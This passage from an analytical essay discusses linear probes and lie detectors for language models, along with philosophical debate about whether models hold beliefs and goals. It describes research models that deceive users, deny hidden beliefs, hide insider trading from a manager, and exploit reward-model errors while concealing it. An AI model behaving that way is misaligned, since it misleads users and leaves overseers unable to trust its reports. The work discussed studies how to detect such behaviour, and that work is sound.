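Probes trained on labelled statements also had trouble with negation. They were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts they hadn't been trained on, but only 37–41% accurate on negated versions of those facts, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" completely would have scored about 18%, so these probes weren't ignoring it. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

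*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that such failures may depend more on the language model than on the probe. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for directions in a model's activations that separate true statements from false ones, and changed activations along these truth directions to test whether the model used them. They found that the direction could differ even between positive and negated statements about cities. One explanation they considered was that models have several truth directions and no general one.

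### True, or what most people would say

Researchers can add negated statements to the training set, but Levinstein and Herrmann think there is a deeper problem. To label statements, researchers need facts that nobody disputes. The true statements in such a set are usually also the ones most people would accept, so a probe could be tracking either truth or common acceptance.

Four statements show how to separate them:

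| Statement | True? | Would most people agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| A goldfish's memory lasts three seconds | no | yes |
| Botanically, a banana is a berry | yes | no |

A probe for truth and a probe for popular opinion would do equally well on the statements about Paris. On 200 statements like the last two, the truth probe should get most right and the popular-opinion probe should get most wrong. Researchers would first have to check that the model answers correctly when asked about these statements, because a low score could otherwise mean that the model makes the same mistake as most people.

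Burns and colleagues' formula can't distinguish truth from popular opinion, because popular opinion is roughly consistent too. People who think a goldfish forgets everything in three seconds will reject the statement that it doesn't. A probe that passed the test with goldfish and bananas might still be tracking what experts say, and researchers rely on experts for their labels. Stories can help. If Ana moves a key to the safe while everyone else thinks it is in the drawer, "the key is in the safe" is true in the story even though most characters would deny it.

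von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, carried out a larger test of this kind. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In ordinary use, a correct answer came with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and a false one with a prompt setting up a character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt.

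In three further tests, the correct answer had some other property that usually goes with falsehood. In the first it was the less likely answer, in the second it contradicted a belief that the model's character held privately, and in the third it disobeyed an instruction. For example, one instruction was to add 7 and 6 and answer in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)" above "[11]".

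The scores below are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a score near zero means the probe nearly always ranks them the wrong way round.

| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer less likely | Character believes the false answer | Correct answer disobeys |
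|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Von Klinski and colleagues developed the last probe themselves and designed its training set to remove these confusions. It also did well on the characters, which it hadn't been trained on. But passing the three special tests doesn't guarantee that a probe will do well on the characters. In another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

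The experiment doesn't separate the true answer from the answer the assistant normally gives, because von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the model, as a helpful assistant, consistently answered correctly. Questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong would separate them. On those questions, a good lie detector should classify the assistant's usual wrong answer as honest, since someone who is sincerely mistaken isn't lying.

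### Probes for deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried to detect when a model tries to give users false beliefs in pursuit of a goal. They told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, followed both instructions with the same true statement, and trained a probe to tell the two cases apart. They then used the probe on more realistic tasks, including one in which the model traded on inside information and often hid this from its manager.

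The probe separated deceptive from honest replies with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it caught 95–99% of deceptive replies at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports a discrepancy in the code that set this threshold and gives a corrected detection rate of 73.2%. At that rate, if 100 of every 100,000 replies were deceptive, the probe would flag about 73 of them along with 999 honest replies, so only about one flagged reply in fifteen would be deceptive.

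The probe also often gave high scores to honest replies where lying would have been useful, and to honest confessions of past wrongdoing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues dropped one test because they couldn't tell whether the model was deceiving anyone or was just confused. Truth probes have a further limitation because a speaker can mislead people without saying anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models do this reliably.

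To test a lie detector properly, researchers need models whose statements contradict their beliefs. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden belief or behaviour and deny it. One type of model treats every user as a woman. Asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it writes "je suis allée", the feminine form, but if a user asks about their gender, it denies having any information about it. The researchers kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

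They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. When ordinary models lied because a prompt told them to, the kind of probe Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used had a median score of 0.85. On the specially trained models it scored 0.52, close to guessing. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Another model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected the cases in a way that gave it an advantage.

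Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity here, since researchers can't show that a model has a belief it denies unless they already have some way of detecting that belief. Researchers usually rely on behaviour. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly.

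### When a state would count as a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. Similarly, an accurate probe may combine information in a way that the model never does.

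Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for an internal state to count as belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** on questions where we expect the model to know the answer, the state should usually match the facts.
- **Coherence:** the state should respect logic and survive rephrasing. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup".
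- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and job applicants.
- **Use:** the model should rely on the state as a belief when it decides what to write. If researchers push "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should give worse advice about what to take out in the rain.

All four standards come in degrees. The failures with negation count against coherence, and the different directions that Marks and Tegmark found count against uniformity. Use is hard to test because a model can use a true belief either to be honest or to deceive. Herrmann and Levinstein don't think it helps much to say that a model has beliefs if none of its states meets the standards reasonably well.

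"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" doesn't adopt Harding's requirement that a representation must be able to misrepresent. It treats the requirement as redundant because a state that represents truth can obviously mark a false sentence as true. Hutto and Myin would object that this assumes what it needs to show, because a state could meet all four of the paper's standards and still not be mistaken when it fails to covary with truth.

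### Which claims need content

The project makes several claims that require different things:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A high score predicts that a reply contradicts the model's usual answer | Covariance |
| Shifting the activation changes the reply | Causal use |
| The score follows truth where truth and popular opinion differ | Covariance on the right test items |
| The model believes that the user is a woman | Something that can be true or false |
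| The model is lying about it | A belief and an assertion that contradicts it |

*Are language models rational?* (2024) explains that a model could have representations without having beliefs. A belief is a special kind of representation whose standard of correctness is truth, so a false belief is defective. Nothing in the first three rows supplies that standard.

*AgentDecept* (2026) shows that probes can detect falsified claims without access to the speaker's beliefs. Its probes read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as that model processed transcripts of tasks carried out by Google's Gemini. A probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 0.979 without using any of Gemini's activations. Such a probe can help an auditor, but it can't show what Gemini believed. The probe also detected only 56.8% of the transcripts with falsified claims when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns,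 and 18.9% when they allowed 1%.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors can be one useful tool among many, from a strong hope, that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. They think the strong hope is well out of reach with current methods but the weak hope remains plausible. Radical enactivists can share the weak hope without changing their view, since a detector can be useful even if it responds only to something that usually accompanies lying.

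The strong hope depends more on one's philosophy. Teleosemanticists can keep it, but they would need better probes and evidence about what training selected a state to do. For a deflationist like Egan, "the model believes that the user is a woman" is a gloss that researchers should use when it helps them. Radical enactivists would deny that an activation has this belief, though they might accept that the model as a whole has it.

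### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

Interpretationists think that to have a belief is to behave in ways that make the most sense if one has it. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. He thought the interpreter has to start by assuming that most of the stranger's beliefs are true, because otherwise the interpreter couldn't connect the stranger's words to the world. Daniel Dennett developed a related view. If interpretationists are right, a model could have a belief even if no single activation means the same thing as that belief.

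A simple version of the approach is already common in AI research. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a definition on which a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. This definition gives the wrong result for the model that secretly treats users as women, because the model denies doing so when asked. A better interpretation would also consider the French translation. It would explain the feminine ending by the hidden belief and the denial by a wish to conceal that belief.

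Probes would still be useful to an interpretationist as evidence of how a model would behave in untested situations. But they couldn't reveal a belief that would make no difference to the model's behaviour in any situation. Herrmann and Levinstein chose to look inside models partly because the models' behaviour offered so little to interpret. Agents that use tools, like those in AgentDecept, now provide more behaviour to interpret.

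A bigger difficulty is that models can play many characters. The same network can argue that the earth is flat in one conversation and correct a flat-earther in the next. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore define a model's beliefs as those of its default assistant. This is sensible for a safety test, but an interpretationist might say that the network has no settled belief, or that each character has its own. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly leave open whether models' outputs are stable enough for us to explain them as the pursuit of goals.

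This approach suits anti-representationalists who object to content in the head but not to talk of what people believe. It doesn't settle the dispute with Hutto and Myin, because someone who attributes beliefs whenever doing so makes sense of behaviour may attribute them to a frog, whereas Hutto and Myin think nothing a frog does is true or false.

### Goals without content

Probes are harder to train for goals than for beliefs. Researchers can label a statement as true by checking the facts, but, as Chalmers points out, they have no similar way to label a goal without already knowing the model's goals. Sparse autoencoders don't solve this problem. Anthropic found a feature in Claude that was active when the model flattered people, but a model can be sycophantic without having the goal of flattering anyone or even the concept of flattery.

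Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by deliberately training a model to have a known goal. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about errors in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders and tests of the model's behaviour. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a version that other researchers can study.

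Chalmers accepts that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees, in a broad sense of "goal" that doesn't require a mind. Hutto and Myin's ur-intentionality, which is directedness without description, might provide a slightly richer sense of "goal", if they would extend it to things that aren't alive. A model's answers would then be directed at high scores because of its training, much as a frog's snap is directed at flies because of its evolution.

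For many safety purposes, this would be enough. An auditor who learns that a model's answers are directed at high scores can expect the model to keep seeking them when one method stops working. But the auditor also needs to know what the model will do when the highest-scoring answer isn't the one that satisfies the user, and directedness without a description doesn't distinguish those two targets. Experiments can distinguish them by creating such cases and observing which target the model pursues. The result would describe the model's dispositions, and a radical enactivist could accept it.

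Goals that work together with false beliefs are harder to explain this way. On a common view, wanting something means acting in ways that would bring it about *if one's beliefs were true*. When someone who wants a drink walks to an empty fridge, we explain the walk by their desire and their false belief that there was a drink in the fridge. Marks and colleagues' model also exploited errors that it had been taught about but never rewarded for exploiting. Selection for particular responses doesn't explain this as easily as it explains the frog's snap, because the model had to combine its aim with information from text.

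An experimenter could teach such a model the false claim that reward models prefer answers with numbered lists. If the model then started writing numbered lists, its training to seek high scores would only partly explain why. A full explanation would also have to mention the false claim. A radical enactivist could say that only the text was false, and that it merely influenced the model. That would be less convincing if the model also recommended numbered lists as a way for another system to get high scores, avoided them when asked for a low-scoring answer, and stopped doing both after learning that the claim was false.
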